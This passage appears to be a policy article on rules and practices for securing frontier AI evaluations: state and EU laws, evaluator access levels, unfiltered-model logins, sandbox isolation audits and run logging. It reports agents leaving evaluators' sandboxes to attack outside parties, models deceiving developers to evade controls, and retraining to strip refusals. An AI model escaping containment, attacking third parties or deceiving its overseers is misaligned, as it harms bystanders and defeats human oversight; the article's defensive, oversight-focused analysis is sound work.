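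California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses internal deployment more directly. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from being copied or altered by insiders or outsiders. The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law has no specific rules for sandboxes or network access.

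SB 53 also sets no minimum level of security, but it requires a company to follow the framework it has published. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which gives the security promises in laboratories' frameworks some legal force. If Anthropic did fall short of its published standard, as a LessWrong post argued, it might now face legal consequences as well as damage to its reputation. However, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

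Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California, but loss of control over a model qualifies only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, but it might have qualified under another category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, though that is debatable. The EU code is broader on this point, since it has signatories report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within days.

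New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's approach to frameworks and weights, but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California generally allows 15 days. A U.S. Senate bill would set the same 72-hour limit for large AI suppliers to the Pentagon, according to The Vanguard USA.

| Rules in effect in December 2026 | Weights | Agents in training or under test | Internal deployment |
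|---|---|---|---|
| US agency practices (voluntary) | Mainly copies that agents might make | Yes, in detail | Possibly, as advice to deployers |
| EU AI Act and its code | Yes, in detail | Partly, through sandboxes that protect weights | Uncertain for models never put on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, through the company's own framework | No specific controls | Yes, through risk assessments |

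Only some of these rules provide for anyone to check compliance. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access to the model, including its source code. Illinois will require audits under SB 315 from 2028, at least about a year and a half after the attack on Hugging Face. If the auditors only check whether a company follows its own framework, a company with a weak framework may still pass.

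### Every check needs access

In May 2026, the British defence think tank RUSI published *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert), a study of how outside evaluators can access frontier models without making them less secure. The study drew on three workshops and consultations, involving 39 experts in all. Google supported the project, and as a developer it has an interest in how much access outsiders get. The study does not cover government regulators or models with published weights.

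Hurel and colleagues use three levels of access from a January 2026 paper by Jacob Charnock and colleagues. The last column below is inferred from what each level includes.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What a thief could gain from the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Questions and answers, with basic documentation | Use of the model until the developer cancels the login |
| AL2, grey-box | Some internal data, such as the probability of each word, and the ability to train the model further | The same, plus a way to train away refusals |
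| AL3, white-box | Weights, architecture, training data and internal findings | A permanent copy of the model |

Evaluators have good reasons to want more than the first level. They can try only a limited number of questions, and their choice of questions may bias the result. They can also mistake the cause of what they see if they don't know how the developer built the model.

The EU code promises independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to unmitigated models (those without safeguards) where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what "sufficient" means. A cautious developer can therefore offer very little and still claim to comply.

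The developer's caution has some basis, because each additional evaluator increases the risk of theft. If each of ten evaluators has an independent 1% chance per year of having its access stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 10%. With hosted access, the developer can cancel a stolen login within minutes of discovering the theft.

RUSI's access and risk matrix gives an indicative severity for each of seven risks under each type of access an evaluator might have. The risks are theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation, bypassed safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. A developer can use the matrix to argue about a particular kind of access instead of about openness in general. But none of the seven risks specifically covers an agent that leaves the evaluator's environment and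 attacks someone unconnected to the evaluation. The study came out two months before Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI found that agents had done this from evaluators' machines, so a revised matrix ought to include it.

The three levels are also a poor fit for checking isolation. RUSI's scheme puts full network configurations in AL3, alongside the weights, but an auditor doesn't need the weights to check whether a sandbox is closed. The auditor could enter a sandbox with no model loaded, try to reach the internet, set off an alarm and time the shutdown. They would also need to see the network map, to look for indirect routes. A leaked map could help an attacker, but the developer can change its network afterwards. Companies can therefore allow much deeper checks of their isolation than of their models, at much lower risk.

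The checkers also have limited capacity. The US government's testing centre at NIST, then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) that the centre lacks the staff and computing power that large technology companies have. Auditing isolation takes less computing power than testing a frontier model, but it requires experienced security engineers, whom the laboratories also want to hire.

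### An evaluator who needs a model without safeguards

A government evaluator testing whether a new model can break into company networks needs a version that doesn't refuse. The version on sale would refuse most of the tasks. Its low score would show that the filters work, but would be little help in judging what a thief could do with the weights, or what the model could do inside the company that built it.

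Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and CAISI's agreements with three companies also support tests in classified environments (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

The developer could give the evaluator the weights, which would let the evaluator remove the safeguards and study the model's internals. It could let the evaluator retrain a hosted copy until the model stops refusing requests. Or it could switch off the filters on a copy running on its own servers and give the evaluator a login. The last option is usually enough for a test of hacking ability. It keeps the weights on the developer's servers and lets the developer end the access at any time.

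This arrangement makes the evaluator somewhat less independent. The developer can see every question and could train its next model to do well on them. It could also supply a version that differs from the one it plans to release, so the evaluator should ask for a signed hash of the weights and a way to confirm that the server is running them, such as confidential computing. If the questions are classified, they presumably can't go to an ordinary company server, and the weights may have to move to a government facility, which would then need protection at least as strong as the developer's.

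If the questions are not classified and the developer hosts the model, the login is the most valuable thing the evaluator holds, because anyone who steals it gets a capable hacking model with no filters. The developer should accept the login only from the evaluator's own machines and let it expire when the test ends. A login that works for two weeks is exposed to theft for about 4% as long as one that works for a year. After the test, the evaluator should try the login again to confirm that it fails.

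The agent's commands run in the evaluator's sandbox, which the developer doesn't control. The danger here is that the agent acts against third parties, as agents did in AISI's July test. The sandbox should connect only to the model, and the developer should switch off any web search it offers over that connection. The developer can watch the model's reasoning while the evaluator watches commands and network traffic. Because each may miss something the other sees, either should be able to stop the run without asking the other.

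The test may also produce working attacks on real software, which can do harm even if nobody steals the login. The two sides therefore need to agree beforehand on who stores the attacks, who tells the software's makers, and when to delete the copies.

### Records for tracing a faulty run

Even a careful evaluator sometimes discovers months later that a setting was wrong. Anthropic had to search transcripts for signs of internet access because nobody had a reliable list of which runs had been online. The commentary in SC Media proposed that evaluators keep a dated record of every run's environment and network policy.

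Suppose an evaluator carries out 50,000 runs for five customers over three months and changes its environment 40 times. Before each run, a script tries to reach the internet, looks up an outside name and stores the results with the environment's version number. In the fourth month, a tester finds an open connection in version 23. The stored results show that the connection opened in version 21 and closed in version 24. The evaluator searches for runs in the three affected versions and finds 3,100, all for two customers. It can tell both of them the same day, and the other three customers don't have to search anything.

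The script would normally have stopped the first faulty run, so the records matter most for faults it didn't test for. For example, every connection test may have passed even though a package service left a route open. The record should therefore also include the versions of shared services, the credentials the run held, the exact model and the instructions it received. At two kilobytes per run, records for all 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed would take up about 280 megabytes.

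Executive Gov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a NIST report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report stresses detailed records of models, agents, infrastructure, identities and outside dependencies, partly because an AI system may act differently when investigators repeat the same situation, so they can't count on reproducing an incident. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST may extend its logging guidance to cover events in a model's life, the origin of its components and forensic evidence.

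The workshop also identified a need for contracts that specify who must report an incident and what each supplier is responsible for. Such terms might have prevented the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. A contract could specify which company tests the connection, how long that company keeps the results and how quickly it must tell customers about a fault.

Keeping evidence conflicts with some of the other advice. The October practices call for single-use infrastructure, but also for preserving environments, logs and blocked actions as far as an investigation needs them. An operator can reconcile the two by sending logs out during the run and freezing a sandbox instead of deleting it whenever an alarm goes off. Weights are harder to deal with because the agencies want operators to preserve the weights and intermediate checkpoints involved in an incident, and each one is another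 file to guard. The operator should encrypt these copies, store them offline and set a date for deciding whether it still needs them.

An evaluator's records are also only as trustworthy as the evaluator, which may be tempted to alter an embarrassing entry. It can remove most of the doubt by sending its customers a hash of each day's records. The hash reveals nothing useful about other customers' tests, but it will no longer match the records if the evaluator later changes a line. For actions on outside systems, the TechRadar article recommends relying on the receiving system's log and treating the agent's account as an unverified claim.
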